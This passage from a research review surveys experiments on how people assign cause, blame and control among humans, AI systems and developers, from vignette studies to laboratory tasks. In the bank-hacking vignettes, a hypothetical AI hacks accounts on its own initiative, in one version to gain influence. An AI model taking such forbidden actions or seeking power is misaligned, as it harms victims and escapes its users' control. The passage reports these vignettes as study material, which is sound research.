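In the stories about nurses, drivers and passengers, the machine makes the mistake and the human fails to stop it. Other researchers vary whether the human, the AI, both, or a company behind them breaks a norm. Participants in these experiments mostly judged blame, cause or responsibility, and only two of the research teams below asked about control.

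### An AI that hacks a bank

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, María Victoria Carro and David Lagnado report five experiments about Henry Brown, who uses a general-purpose AI assistant. In every version, either Brown or the AI hacks hundreds of bank accounts, costing the bank and its customers millions of dollars. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much each party caused the loss, how much blame it deserved and how well it could foresee the outcome. They also rated how likely the loss would have been without each party's contribution. This is a graded form of the but-for test, in which a low rating means the participant thought the loss depended heavily on that party.

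About 160 people each read one of three stories. In one, Brown orders the AI to get money by breaking into the accounts. In another, he only asks it to "generate money quickly", and it decides by itself to hack the bank. In the third, he tells the AI that he wants money for a political campaign but doesn't ask it for anything. The AI concludes that money would give it more influence and hacks the bank.

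When Brown ordered the hacking, participants thought the loss depended about equally on him and on the AI, rating its likelihood at 24 without him and 22 without the AI. Yet they rated him as more of a cause (82 against 62) and blamed him more (87 against 47), although both had broken the norm against theft and it was the AI that took the money. A belief that Brown had more influence therefore can't easily explain why they rated him as more of a cause.

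Carro and Lagnado suggest that participants saw the AI as a tool under Brown's command, whereas a human accomplice could have refused. They cite an earlier study in which one person told another to do harm, and people generally saw the person who did the harm as the actual cause. The wording may also have widened the gap, because only this story of the three calls Brown "malicious".

When the AI chose the hacking itself, the causal ratings reversed, to 51 for Brown and 80 for the AI. Some of this change fits participants' beliefs about influence, since they now thought the loss would have been more likely without Brown (41) than without the AI (19). The story says that Brown's request triggered the hacking, so by the but-for test the loss still depended on him, though readers may have supposed that another user would have triggered it. Brown also no longer intended a crime or broke a norm,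 so the experiment can't show which of these differences lowered his rating.

His ratings hardly fell any further (48 for cause and 49 for blame) when he only described his plans to a chatbot and asked for nothing. These ratings are high given how little he did.

| What happened | Cause: Brown | Cause: AI | Likelihood of loss without Brown | Likelihood of loss without the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
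| Brown orders the hacking, AI does it | 82 | 62 | 24 | 22 |
| Brown asks for money, AI chooses hacking | 51 | 80 | 41 | 19 |
| AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 48 | 78 | 48 | 29 |
| AI orders the hacking, Brown does it | 84 | 56 | 29 | 31 |
| AI asks for money, Brown chooses hacking | 93 | 27 | 23 | 46 |

### The same stories with the roles swapped

The last two rows of the table come from an experiment in which the AI gives the instructions and Brown does the hacking, so a human and an AI can be compared in the same role. In every role, people rated the human as more of a cause than the AI. Brown scored 82 for ordering the hacking, and the AI scored 56 for giving the same order. When the instruction was only to make money, Brown scored 51 and the AI scored 27. But participants' answers about how much the loss depended on each party did not differ reliably between human and AI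 in any role.

Participants may have had good reasons for treating them differently. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI obeys nine criminal orders in ten and a person obeys one in ten. An order to the AI then raises the chance of a hack by about 90 percentage points, and an order to the person by about 10, so whoever commands the AI has more influence by Schölkopf and Jin's measure. The person can also refuse more easily than an AI built to obey, and so has more control. But if participants had reasoned this way, we would expect their answers about how much the loss depended on each party to reflect it. Carro and Lagnado did not ask about control directly.

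### A developer who cut corners

In another experiment, Carro and Lagnado added the company that developed the AI. In the version where Brown orders the hacking, the company has found in testing that its AI could identify banking systems and suggest ways to attack them, but releases it to beat competitors. When participants rated how much each party caused the outcome, Brown received 86, the company 78 and the AI 54.

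When the story included the company, participants thought the loss was much more likely to have happened without Brown (59, compared with 24 in the story without the company). They may have reasoned that some other criminal would have exploited such a flaw. But Brown's causal rating did not fall, and he still got the most blame (88). This is the clearest sign in these experiments that a person who breaks a serious norm can keep a high causal rating even when people think the outcome depended much less on that person.

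In the story where Brown asked only for money, the company had failed to test the AI properly. Participants rated the company 82 as a cause, the AI 73 and Brown 38. Carro and Lagnado compare Brown's 38 with the 51 he received in an earlier story without the company. The drop resembles causal superseding, in which one party's violation makes another seem less of a cause. But only the earlier story mentioned Brown's political campaign, which may explain part of the drop. In a separate experiment with 50 people that left out both the campaign and the company, Brown's rating was 42, so the company may have lowered it by only about four points.

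This version of Brown also left the AI running unsupervised while he went grocery shopping. The company said it expected users to watch the AI continuously, and that doing so might have caught the hacking in time. Like the distracted driver Robyn, Brown gave up a chance to stop the loss, but participants blamed him much less than they blamed the AI or the company. People may not expect an ordinary user to supervise software the way a driver must supervise a car, particularly when the company has neglected its own tests.

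The number of parties in the story also affects causal ratings. In the last experiment, Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. When Brown asked only for money, his causal rating fell to 25, although his request was the same and participants rated each party separately. When he ordered the hacking, his rating was 89, so mentioning more parties did not help him once he had broken a norm himself.

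### When one party errs and when both do

Studies largely agree that when only one party breaks a norm, people blame that party, whether it is human or not. *Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) reports three studies, with 628 people in total, that used stories about automated driving, medicine and military decisions. In each story a human and a machine acted independently. Participants blamed an agent that broke a norm more than one that followed the norms, and the size of this difference did not depend on whether the agent was human or a machine. In the third study, the more blame participants gave to one agent, the less they gave to the other, regardless of which was human.

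Awad, Levine and colleagues, in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, found the same pattern for single errors. In their stories, a car has one driver who drives and another who monitors and can take over, and either may be a human or a machine. In one kind of story, the car is on a safe course until the monitor wrongly steers it into a pedestrian, who dies. Among 786 Americans who rated blame and cause from 0 to 100, making the error raised a driver's rating by 64 points, while being human raised it by 2, which was not a reliable difference.

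In the other kind of story, the main driver heads towards the pedestrian and the monitor fails to swerve, so both err. The human's rating was about 17 points higher than the machine's. The car and its maker scored 68 when machines filled both roles, but 57 when a human was monitoring and 53 when a human was the main driver, even though the machine did exactly the same thing in each pair of stories.

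The two drivers had equal influence by the but-for test, because either could have saved the pedestrian. So the extra blame for the human does not reflect greater influence, unless participants assumed that the human was better able to notice the danger. In their summary of the stories, Awad and colleagues do not mention how much time the human had to react.

This bias was 17 points in each of the first two experiments, 11 when 375 people read the story as a realistic newspaper article, and under 3 in a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans who also read such articles. A difference of 3 points is small for one reader, but it could still matter to public opinion if most people lean the same way. The data for the first three experiments date from 2016 and 2017, before an automated car first killed a pedestrian, so opinions may have changed.

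The insurance reviewer is in the same position as the monitoring driver. For the two errors she could spot, she and the AI both made a mistake. For the other 18, she made no avoidable mistake, so observers' judgments of her depend largely on whether they count her approval as a mistake anyway.

### A machine with nobody beside it

Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021), in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, found the opposite bias. Each participant read several crash stories, either all with a human driver or all with a machine driver, and rated the driver's blame and causal role. In two studies, with 198 and 317 people, participants gave machines more blame overall than humans for the same mistakes, and higher causal ratings.

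Participants in Franklin and colleagues' study thought the machine was slightly more likely than the human to make a mistake (5.4 against 5.0 on average). This is evidence against one explanation the researchers considered, that people blame machines more because they expect them to drive better. They think people may hold machines to a higher standard even while doubting their skill, but they did not test this.

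Their second study also shows that people respond to what a driver could have done. Participants blamed drivers most for mistakes in simple situations, less in unfamiliar ones and least in complex ones, with average totals of 367, 306 and 234 out of 500 across five stories. Drivers are less able to avoid mistakes in hard situations, so blame should fall this way if it depends on control. Ratings of cause also fell, from 383 to 313 to 251, even though the driver's mistake caused the crash in every story. Participants may therefore have considered the driver's ability when they rated cause.

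### Sharing responsibility with an AI colleague

A third group of experiments leaves open which team member made the mistake. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, told participants about an employee who approves bank loans in a two-member team with either an AI system or another employee. An audit finds that the team has done something wrong, such as discriminating against applicants. Participants used a slider from 0 to 100 to divide responsibility between the two members.

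| Study | Whose share | With an AI partner | With a human partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 302 people, discrimination | Their own | 48 | 41 |
| 602 people, falsified client records | An employee's | 65 | 51 |
| Same study, wrong file numbers | An employee's | 65 | 54 |
| 296 people, loans clients could not repay | Their own | 59 | 48 |
| 601 people, discrimination | An employee's | 64 | 55 |
| Same study, discrimination | Their own | 56 | 45 |

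People accepted more responsibility when they imagined working with an AI than with a colleague, although people usually shift blame away from themselves. Participants in the first row's study still put slightly more than half of the responsibility on the AI, since the shares in that row are below 50. They also only imagined the job and had nothing to lose by accepting responsibility.

Nyilasy and colleagues propose that people see an AI as having less freedom to decide than a human. In the study with 602 people, this difference in perceived autonomy accounted for about 5 of the 12 points by which an AI partner raised the human's share of responsibility. That figure may be too high, like Zhai and colleagues' figures for foresight, because participants rated autonomy after dividing responsibility. It is also unclear from the slider whether people held the human more responsible or only the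 AI less, because moving it towards one moves it away from the other.

A human's share of responsibility can also fall when an AI is involved. In *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, 300 participants read about a legal decision with low, moderate or high AI involvement. On scales from 1 to 7, ratings of the human's control fell from 5.1 to 3.9 to 3.3 as AI involvement grew, and ratings of the human's responsibility fell from 5.6 to 4.4 to 3.9. This is what we would expect if people judge responsibility by control. But the stories described how much authority the human had to intervene, so the control ratings may reflect little more than what participants had been told. These results are compatible with those of Nyilasy and colleagues, who compared an AI with a human colleague rather than varying how much the AI did.

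### Why the results conflict

*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* attributes the disagreement between Awad et al. and Franklin et al. to what each study compares. The table applies this idea to the other experiments.

| Study | Who acted | Who broke a norm | Who got more blame or responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meier and colleagues | Human and machine, independently | Varied | Whoever broke the norm |
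| Awad and colleagues, one error | Two drivers sharing a car | The monitor | The monitor |
| Awad and colleagues, two errors | Two drivers sharing a car | Both | The human |
| Carro and Lagnado, hacking ordered | User and AI | Both | The human |
| Nyilasy and colleagues | Employee with an AI or a colleague | Someone on the team | The human got a larger share beside an AI |
| Franklin and colleagues | One driver, human or machine | That driver | The machine |

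When a story has one clear wrongdoer, people name that party. If both the human and the AI broke the norm, or nobody knows which of them did, the norm no longer distinguishes them, and people lean towards naming the human, probably because they assume a person had more freedom to choose. In Franklin and colleagues' stories, the driver acts alone, so readers of the machine version have no human driver to name. Different people judged the human and the machine, so nobody had to choose between them.

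The findings still conflict in two ways. Meier and colleagues found that a norm violation counted equally against humans and machines, but Carro and Lagnado found that it counted more against the human. When only the AI chose to hack, participants rated it 29 points higher than Brown as a cause. When only Brown chose to, they rated him 65 points higher than the AI. One possible reason is that the machines in Meier and colleagues' stories acted independently, while Brown and the AI gave each other instructions, which may have reminded participants that an AI normally works for someone. The findings also conflict on whether blame for one party reduces blame for another. Meier and colleagues found that it did for both humans and machines, whereas in Carro and Lagnado's experiment, adding the company lowered Brown's ratings but not the AI's.

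### Good and bad outcomes

All the stories so far have bad outcomes. *Guilty Artificial Minds* (Stuart and Kneer, 2021) varied the outcome in a story about Jarvis, who spreads a new fertilizer that pollutes groundwater. Jarvis is an employee, a company or a robot that makes its own decisions, and either knows about the pollution or does not. Many people fall seriously ill if the season is dry, but nobody does if it is rainy, because the fertilizer washes away. The weather is luck, so Jarvis has the same control in both seasons.

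The 513 participants rated blame from 1 to 7. Their ratings depended most on whether the robot, Jarvis, knew about the pollution, which makes sense because an agent can't choose to avoid a danger it doesn't know about. Whether the harm occurred made almost no difference on average, but it had opposite effects on blame for different parties. When Jarvis did not know, people blamed the employee and the company more if the harm occurred. They blamed Jarvis less when the harm occurred than when it was avoided by luck, although this difference was barely statistically significant when Jarvis knew and not significant when it did not.

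Stuart and Kneer suggest that after real harm, people look for a human who is truly responsible. If so, a bad outcome would shift blame from an AI to the person who works with it, even though neither one's influence has changed. Their story has only one agent, so they could not test this.

In *Intelligence brings responsibility* (Longin, Bahrami and Deroy, 2023), 746 participants read about a driver whose car had an AI warning system. The system was either active or inactive, and the car either crashed or avoided the crash. Participants rated responsibility on a scale from −100 to 100. When the AI was active, its responsibility rating was 86 points higher if the car avoided the crash than if it crashed. The driver's rating differed by only 3 points.

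The researchers call this an outcome bias in the AI's favour, but it could partly reflect the AI's actual influence, since a warning changes the outcome when it prevents a crash but does not cause the crash when the driver crashes anyway.

The driver's ratings are harder to defend. When the car crashed, people held the driver 28 points less responsible if the AI had been active than if it had been inactive. Yet a driver who gets an accurate warning has a better chance of noticing the danger, and so has more control. Longin and colleagues had considered that better-informed drivers might seem more responsible, but found the reverse. In a further crash experiment with 194 people, drivers did not share responsibility with a warning system that had no AI. Participants called both systems tools, so the AI label seems to have reduced the responsibility they assigned to the driver.

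The severity of harm may matter less than whether any harm occurs. In Nyilasy and colleagues' study, the share of a human working with an AI was 65 whether the team had falsified clients' finances or only mixed up file numbers.

### Control over a bad outcome

Jones-Jang and Park (2023), in *How do people react to AI failure?*, asked directly about the decision-maker's control, not that of a person supervising an AI. Their 541 American participants read either that a patient died after brain surgery or that they themselves had lost a lawsuit over stolen savings. The surgeon or jury was either human or an AI. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how much control the surgeon or jury had over the outcome, and how fair the decision was.

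Participants thought the AI had less control than the human, which made them more lenient towards it, but only by 0.03 points on the fairness scale. Overall, they still judged the AI's decisions less fair than the human's (2.3 against 2.7), partly because they thought it had performed less consistently. In a second experiment, with 599 people, participants judged an AI's decision more harshly if experts had put the chance of success at 97% than at 50%. The same change made no difference to judgments of humans.

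Every story ended badly, so the experiments can't show whether a bad outcome changes how much control people perceive. The human surgeon was also a veteran with a Harvard degree, and the AI had no such credentials, which may have affected the control ratings. People who think an AI surgeon had little control over a death may think its makers or the hospital had more, but Jones-Jang and Park did not ask about them.

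### Varying outcome, norm and influence separately

None of these experiments varies the outcome, the norm and the human's influence independently. Carro and Lagnado change the norm and the human's part in the crime together, and the bank always loses the money. Awad and colleagues vary who errs, but a pedestrian always dies. Longin and colleagues vary the outcome and whether the AI is active, but not whether the driver breaks a rule. *Credit and blame for AI–generated content* independently varies whether a blog post is helpful or harmful and whether its author wrote it by hand, with a standard language model or with one trained on his own writing. In every version, the author skims the post before publishing it, so his care never varies.

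Vignettes also make the judgment easier than usual, because participants are told exactly who did what. In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Feigh, 2026), people played a game with several AI agents in which the results of each decision were delayed. Players often failed to identify which actions had caused a failure and blamed the wrong agents. They then changed decisions that had little to do with the problem.

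A fuller experiment could vary three features of the insurance story at once: how much time the reviewer has per case, whether she skips the sign-in form and whether the clerk corrects the mistake. Separate groups could rate her control, causal role and blame in each of the eight versions, which would show how much each feature affects each judgment.

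## Laboratory tasks that measure the human's real influence

In laboratory tasks, participants work with an automated system or watch someone else do so, and researchers calculate the person's influence from the recorded choices. They can then compare this with how much influence people think the person had. This avoids a problem with vignettes, in which the experimenter decides how much influence each character has but readers may picture it differently. Most of the studies below asked about responsibility or about reliance on the system, and only a driving-simulator study reports answers to a question about control.

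### How ResQu works

Douer and Meyer's ResQu model is built on entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Imagine a worker who accepts or rejects items on a production line, with an alarm that shows red when it classifies an item as faulty and green when it does not. If all we know is that she rejects half the items, predicting her next choice is like predicting a coin toss, and the entropy is 1 bit. If she rejects everything, there is nothing left to predict and the entropy is 0. For a choice X whose options have probabilities p(x), the formula is:

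H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Her choice is usually easier to predict for someone who can see the alarm's signal, Y. The uncertainty that then remains, on average, is the conditional entropy H(X|Y). The ResQu score is the fraction of the original uncertainty that remains:

responsibility = H(X|Y) / H(X)

The score is 0 if the signal completely determines her choice and 1 if it has no bearing on it.

Suppose the alarm is balanced, so that it shows red half the time, and the worker follows it 90% of the time whichever colour it shows. She then rejects half the items, so H(X) is 1. The rest of the calculation is:

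H(X|Y) = −(0.9 × log₂ 0.9) − (0.1 × log₂ 0.1) = 0.14 + 0.33 = 0.47

Her score is 0.47. If she followed the alarm 99% of the time, her score would be 0.08. The score is not the percentage of cases in which she overrules the alarm, since overruling it one time in ten already gives almost half the maximum.

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, expand the numerator as H(X,Y) − H(X), where H(X,Y) is the uncertainty about the choice X and the signal Y together. This is a misprint, which they repeat in a later paper. The uncertainty that remains about the choice once the signal is known is H(X,Y) − H(Y). The misprint makes no difference with a balanced alarm, because H(X) and H(Y) are both 1. But suppose the alarm shows red for one item in ten, and the worker ignores it and rejects half the items at random. The correct formula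 gives her 1, as the model intends for someone whose choices do not depend on the system, while the misprinted one gives her 0.47.

### What the score leaves out

A worker who ignores the alarm and tosses a coin for every item gets the highest possible score. This is defensible for a measure of influence, because the coin decides which items leave the factory. But she has no control in the sense used here, since she never notices which items are faulty. A high score shows only that the person's choices were independent of the system, and those choices may have made the results worse.

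A low score is just as easy to misread. An inspector who examines every item and always agrees with the alarm scores 0, and so does one who copies the alarm without looking. The formula uses only their choices, which are identical, so the score does not reflect that only the first inspector could have noticed and stopped a mistake.

The score also gives every choice the same weight, whatever is at stake. The insurance reviewer who approves all 1,000 of the AI's decisions scores 0. If the AI refused about half of all claims and she caught the two errors she could spot, she would score about 0.02, even though she would have prevented a tenth of the harmful errors.

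Finally, the score is an average over many decisions, so it can't show who caused a particular accident. A worker who follows the alarm 99% of the time has a score of 0.08, but an accident that happened when she overruled a correct alarm would depend entirely on her. Douer and Meyer designed the score to look forward, for people choosing between system designs. They consider the 1/(N+1) measure unsuitable for that purpose because it concerns one known set of actions and one known outcome. Their model also assumes that the person and the system have known abilities and behave the same way over time, and it ignores how long the person has to react, which is most of the problem for the ten-second reviewer.

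Measures for single events also have problems. George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2025), in *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions*, score a movement by how many safe movements it takes away from someone else. In their example, a robot cuts across a pedestrian's path and leaves the pedestrian with 30% fewer safe movements than if the robot had kept its speed and direction, so the robot scores 0.3. If two movers accelerate towards a third standing between them, and either alone would have hit it, both score 0. The but-for test fails in the same way when there are two sufficient causes, and George and colleagues recommend measures of group responsibility for such cases.

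Their measure also depends on a norm, because it compares what someone did with the move people would expect in that situation. Anyone who makes the expected move scores 0 towards everyone else, and a score below 0 counts as courteous. People who step aside for each other score 0 if everyone expects them to step aside, and below 0 if everyone expects them to hold their course. A change in the norm therefore changes the person's influence by this measure, so an observer whose judgment changed with it would be tracking influence correctly. ResQu has no such baseline, which makes it more useful for testing whether norms distort judgment.

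### Sorting items with an alarm

Douer and Meyer tested the model with a simulated quality-control task. On each trial, students at Tel Aviv University saw a rectangle and decided whether it was an intact or defective item. Defective items tended to be longer, but the lengths overlapped, so participants couldn't be certain from length alone. A red or green signal from an automated system appeared at the same time as the rectangle. Participants gained a point for each correct decision, lost one for rejecting an intact item and two for accepting a defective one. They saw the result after every trial and did 100 trials with each of two systems.

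The first experiment, with 60 students, varied how accurate the person and the system were. The weaker system classified 69% of items correctly and the stronger one 87%. The researchers changed how much the lengths overlapped so that half the students were about as accurate as the weaker system and the other half about as accurate as the stronger one. For each combination, they compared the ResQu score from the participants' actual choices with the score calculated for an ideal user, who weighs both sources of information perfectly.

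A second experiment, with 30 students, gave weak participants two strong systems. One was set to weigh the two kinds of mistake as the participants' payoffs did. The other was set to avoid missing defects even if that meant many false alarms, so it showed red on about 80% of trials, and only half of its red signals were right. An ideal user should rely on the second system much less, even though it is just as good at telling the items apart.

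After using each system, participants rated three statements from 1 to 7: that they had used its signals, that they had relied on it more than on their own abilities, and that they could have done about as well without it. The researchers reversed the first two ratings and averaged all three, so a higher score means the participant claimed a larger contribution. None of the statements mentions control or blame, or uses the word "responsible".

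| Participant and system | Ideal user's score | Measured score | Own rating, 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak participant, weak system | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Weak participant, strong system | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Strong participant, weak system | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Strong participant, strong system | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |
| Second experiment: weak participant, strong system | 12% | 43% | 2.3 |
| Second experiment: weak participant, strong system that overuses red | 73% | 85% | 4.2 |

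Participants' ratings roughly followed their measured influence, with a correlation of 0.94 between the average rating and the average measured score across the six combinations. This is good evidence that people can tell which of two systems gives them more influence, but it does not show that each person judged accurately, because the averages hide any differences between individuals.

The ratings also seem to have depended more on how good participants thought the system was than on what they had done. In the first experiment, Douer and Meyer estimated that about a third of the effect of the conditions on self-ratings ran through the participant's measured influence. When they added participants' opinions of the system and of themselves to the analysis, the opinion of the system became the strongest link between the conditions and the self-ratings. Judging one's own influence by the quality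 of the system works in a task with feedback after every trial, where people soon learn how accurate the system is. It would mislead someone who misjudged the system, as many users of a new AI tool might.

Weak participants with a strong system departed furthest from the ideal. They should have contributed 12%, because only an unusually long or short rectangle gave them a reason to overrule the signal, but they contributed 46% in the first experiment and 43% in the second. They overestimated their own ability to judge the rectangles and would have scored better by following every signal. Their influence was real but mostly unhelpful, so a high ResQu score in a factory or hospital does not prove good oversight.

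### Do observers give others more responsibility?

Judgments in workplaces and courts come from people who did not operate the system. To study how people judge someone else's responsibility, Douer and Meyer first asked the same students to rate the statement "a human remains responsible for the classification process" for a person aided by the system. They concluded that the students rated another person's responsibility much like their own.

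The comparison can't support that conclusion. The statement about another person uses the word "responsible", while the statements about oneself are about reliance and contribution. The researchers also rescaled both sets of ratings before comparing them, which removes any difference in overall level. Before rescaling, ratings for another person were higher. In the first experiment, for instance, weak participants using the strong system gave another person 4.3 and themselves 2.5. That gap might come from the different questions, so it doesn't show a bias against others either. The experiment shows only that both ratings fell when the system was better.

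A later study, *Judging One’s Own or Another Person’s Responsibility in Interactions With Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2022), asked actors and observers the same questions. In each of 30 pairs of engineering students, one student, the actor, classified the items. The other, the observer, sat behind the actor and could see the rectangles, the signals, the actor's choices and the results. All the actors were weak classifiers, and each pair used both a weak system and a strong one. Afterwards, both students rated the actor's contribution in separate parts of the laboratory so that they could not compare answers.

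| | Weak system | Strong system |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal user's score | 69% | 12% |
| Actor's measured score | 81% | 49% |
| Actor's rating of own contribution, 1 to 7 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Observer's rating of the actor's contribution, 1 to 7 | 4.2 | 3.1 |

The paper's abstract supports two readings. It reports that actors and observers assessed the actor's responsibility "similarly", but also that observers gave too little weight to the system's abilities and might hold users responsible for outcomes when those users had rightly trusted the system. Both can be true because the ratings showed no reliable overall difference between the two roles, but the difference varied with the system's strength. Observers gave the actor more responsibility than actors gave themselves with the strong system and slightly less with the weak one, and this difference in pattern was statistically reliable. The researchers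 do not report a separate test of the 0.6-point gap for the strong system.

Observers seem to have reacted too little to the change of system. On a rating scale converted to 0–100, the actors' own ratings fell by 33 points when the system improved, and the observers' ratings fell by 18. The actors' measured score fell by 32 points, though nobody has shown that the rating scale matches the scale of the measured score. Observers also saw less of a difference when both students said at the end which system the actor had relied on more. Actors said they had relied much more on the strong system, while observers thought the actor had relied on it only slightly more.

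Douer and Meyer had expected observers to overrate the actor mainly with the weak system, where more goes wrong, but the ratings of contribution showed the opposite pattern. They still count this prediction as supported, based on participants' ratings of ability. Actors thought they were better than the weak system, although the two were equally good. Observers who saw the weak system first rated it slightly higher than the actor, but the difference was not statistically reliable.

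The finding is narrow, since it comes from 30 pairs of engineering students, the mistakes harmed nobody, and the researchers did not ask about blame. The observers also watched every trial and saw every result, which a manager or juror rarely does. Douer and Meyer suggest that more distant observers may be more biased, and cite their own study of a factory control room, where managers held operators more responsible than was justified.

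### One option left

An AI can also reduce the influence of the person overseeing it by removing some of their choices. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 participants oversee a simulated delivery drone. Participants watched ten short videos of flights in which the drone ran into trouble, such as bad weather or a broken camera. Six possible actions then appeared on the screen, and participants had seven seconds to pick one or reject them all. An AI greyed out options it classed as unsafe, leaving different groups with six, four, two or one to choose from. The correct action was always among those left in the first nine videos, but in the tenth every action led to a crash.

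After the tenth video, participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that they had been responsible for the crash. Participants with one option felt less responsible than those with two, four or six, whose ratings did not differ reliably from one another. They also felt that they had caused the crash less and could have foreseen it less. Ratings of the developer's responsibility did not differ reliably between the groups.

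None of the participants could have prevented the last crash, so by the but-for test none of the four groups had any influence over it. If their feelings had matched their influence over that crash, the groups would have given similar ratings. But the people with several options did not know that all of them would fail, and because some looked plausible, they had good reason to think that another choice might have worked. Martin and Cushman's participants made a similar mistake about the doctor whose only alternative was a placebo.

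The other groups' higher ratings may also have a simpler explanation. In the first nine videos, participants with one option were unlikely to make a mistake, because the AI had left only the correct action, and they did make better decisions than everyone else. Many in the other groups had probably crashed the drone earlier through their own choices. When asked about "the crash", some may have been thinking of those avoidable failures or judging their performance as a whole, in which case their higher ratings would be accurate. Asking about the last video alone would have distinguished the two explanations.

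Faas and colleagues conclude that designers can remove unsafe options without reducing the overseer's sense of responsibility, provided that a meaningful choice remains. But they warn that an AI could leave one good option and one obviously bad one, so that the person formally chooses but in practice only confirms the AI's choice. The study did not test this, because its AI always removed the least suitable options first. If people feel responsible whenever they have two options, they would accept responsibility in a system that gives them almost no control. Participants could always reject every option, but they did so in fewer than 2% of decisions, probably because rejecting could not save the drone.

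The questionnaire also included the statement "I felt like I was in control over the crash of the drone", which is close to this report's question. The 2026 paper does not give the responses.

### A shared commute

The drone study asked people about their own part, whereas Tsirtsis, Gomez-Rodriguez and Gerstenberg, in *Towards a computational model of responsibility judgments in sequential human-AI collaboration*, asked 50 observers to judge both a human and an AI. Each watched 16 simulated trips in which Jane and an AI drive her car across a grid of streets and arrive late for work. Jane knows which roads are closed, and the AI knows where traffic is congested. One of them drives first. At some point the AI asks Jane who should drive the rest of the way, and she decides. Observers then rated from 0 to 100 how responsible Jane and the AI were for the delay.

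The 16 trips formed eight pairs. Within a pair, both drivers took the same route, Jane made the same decision and the car was late. The trips differed only in whether a traffic spot was clear or congested on a street the drivers never used. If it was clear, the other driver would have taken that street and arrived on time, so the delay depended on Jane's decision. If it was congested, they would have been late whatever she decided. Each pair therefore varied Jane's influence while keeping the outcome and the norm fixed.

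Observers held Jane about 6.5 points more responsible when the other decision would have saved the trip. The 95% interval runs from −0.75 to 13.8, so the effect might be zero, and even the upper end is small given that her but-for influence changed completely. Observers' judgments seem not to have tracked her influence.

But Jane's control hardly changed between the versions. She did not know at the start whether the traffic spot was congested, so she usually could not tell which decision was right. Observers who considered her control, and not only what would have happened, should have rated her similarly in both versions. Observers also held Jane more responsible when her decision was wrong given what she knew at the time, which supports this reading. By contrast, the people who judged the cab driver in the bridge story seem to have considered only whether the deaths depended on him.

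Observers held Jane more responsible than the AI across the trips. The researchers tried several formulas to predict the ratings. The best one for Jane combined how likely she had been to make the other decision with how likely that decision was to succeed, and its predictions correlated at 0.83 with the average ratings. The best one for the AI used only how long it had driven and had a correlation of 0.96, although ratings of the AI varied little from trip to trip.

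The formulas that fitted the averages did not describe most individuals. When Tsirtsis and colleagues fitted each observer separately, the time Jane had spent driving best predicted the ratings of 21 of the 50 observers, the largest group, while the combined formula was best for only three. Driving time is easy to see but a poor guide to influence, since a single wrong turn can lose a trip that someone else drives almost to the end. A person who signs off on an AI's work for eight hours a day puts in a lot of time even if the AI makes nearly all the decisions, so observers who judge by time would hold her more responsible than her influence justifies.

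### Felt control at the wheel

In the driving-simulator study *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, 24 people wore virtual-reality headsets and steered along a country road at a fixed 50 km/h, overtaking slower traffic while an automated system also steered. In every automated trial, the system failed without warning and steered toward a motorcyclist, whom the car would have hit if the driver had not stepped in. After each trial, drivers rated from 1 to 10 how strongly they agreed that they had sufficient control over the vehicle and that they felt responsible for the driving.

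Each driver tried two ways of sharing the steering. In shared control, the driver and the system both pushed on the wheel continuously. In traded control, the system stopped steering when the driver pushed hard enough and resumed when the driver relaxed. The researchers expected drivers to feel more control when they reacted faster, steered more smoothly, used less force or kept further from a collision. They expected drivers to feel more responsible when they took over more often or steered further from the system's planned path.

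The study confirmed none of these seven links between behaviour and the ratings of control or responsibility. The result for reaction time was the opposite of the prediction, as drivers who reacted more slowly felt more in control. The researchers considered complacency as an explanation, since someone who feels in control may relax and react late. Complacency can't explain the whole pattern, though, because drivers both felt more control and reacted faster under shared control than under traded control. Another possibility is that a late reaction needs a bigger movement of the wheel, which feels more like taking charge than an early nudge does.

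In a further exploratory analysis, drivers who strayed further from the system's path felt less in control. Their influence would probably be higher on a ResQu-style measure, because the system determined less of what the car did. Several drivers wrote that when the wheel pushed against them, it felt as if the system was taking control away. A driver who has to fight the system may therefore change the car's path a great deal and still feel little control.

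These results are compatible with a link between felt and real control. The driver's action was necessary in every automated trial, so the most important part of the driver's influence never varied, leaving little variation for the ratings to reflect. The one large difference in the design was between the two ways of sharing the wheel. There, feeling and performance agreed, since shared control gave both faster reactions and a stronger sense of control. The sample was also small, and the researchers present their findings as preliminary.

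People can also feel more in control without gaining any real control. *Task-irrelevant object response to action enhances the sense of agency* reports that people felt more in control of an object that automation was moving if the object responded to their actions in a way irrelevant to the task. An "approve" button that flashes when the insurance reviewer presses it might likewise make her feel more in control, but it would not help her find any of the other 18 errors. People at the controls may judge their own control less reliably than Beckers and colleagues' readers judged the distracted driver's, because they rely partly on how the controls feel.

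## Evidence from workplaces and courts

People who assign responsibility in factories and courts usually did not see what happened. They are judging real losses, and some of them have a stake in who is held responsible. In laboratory studies, observers watch every choice and the mistakes harm nobody.

### A dairy control room

*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) applied the ResQu model to a cheese factory in Israel, where operators watch 30 milk tanks from a control room. When a sensor signals that a tank is empty, the operator presses a button that flushes it with detergent before the next delivery. About once a month, one of the sensors short-circuits and signals that a tank is empty when it still holds milk. If the operator presses the button then, the detergent ruins the milk, and about five minutes later the production line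 starts making green product. An operator who doubts an alert can walk to the tank, climb a ladder and look inside, which takes about 15 minutes.

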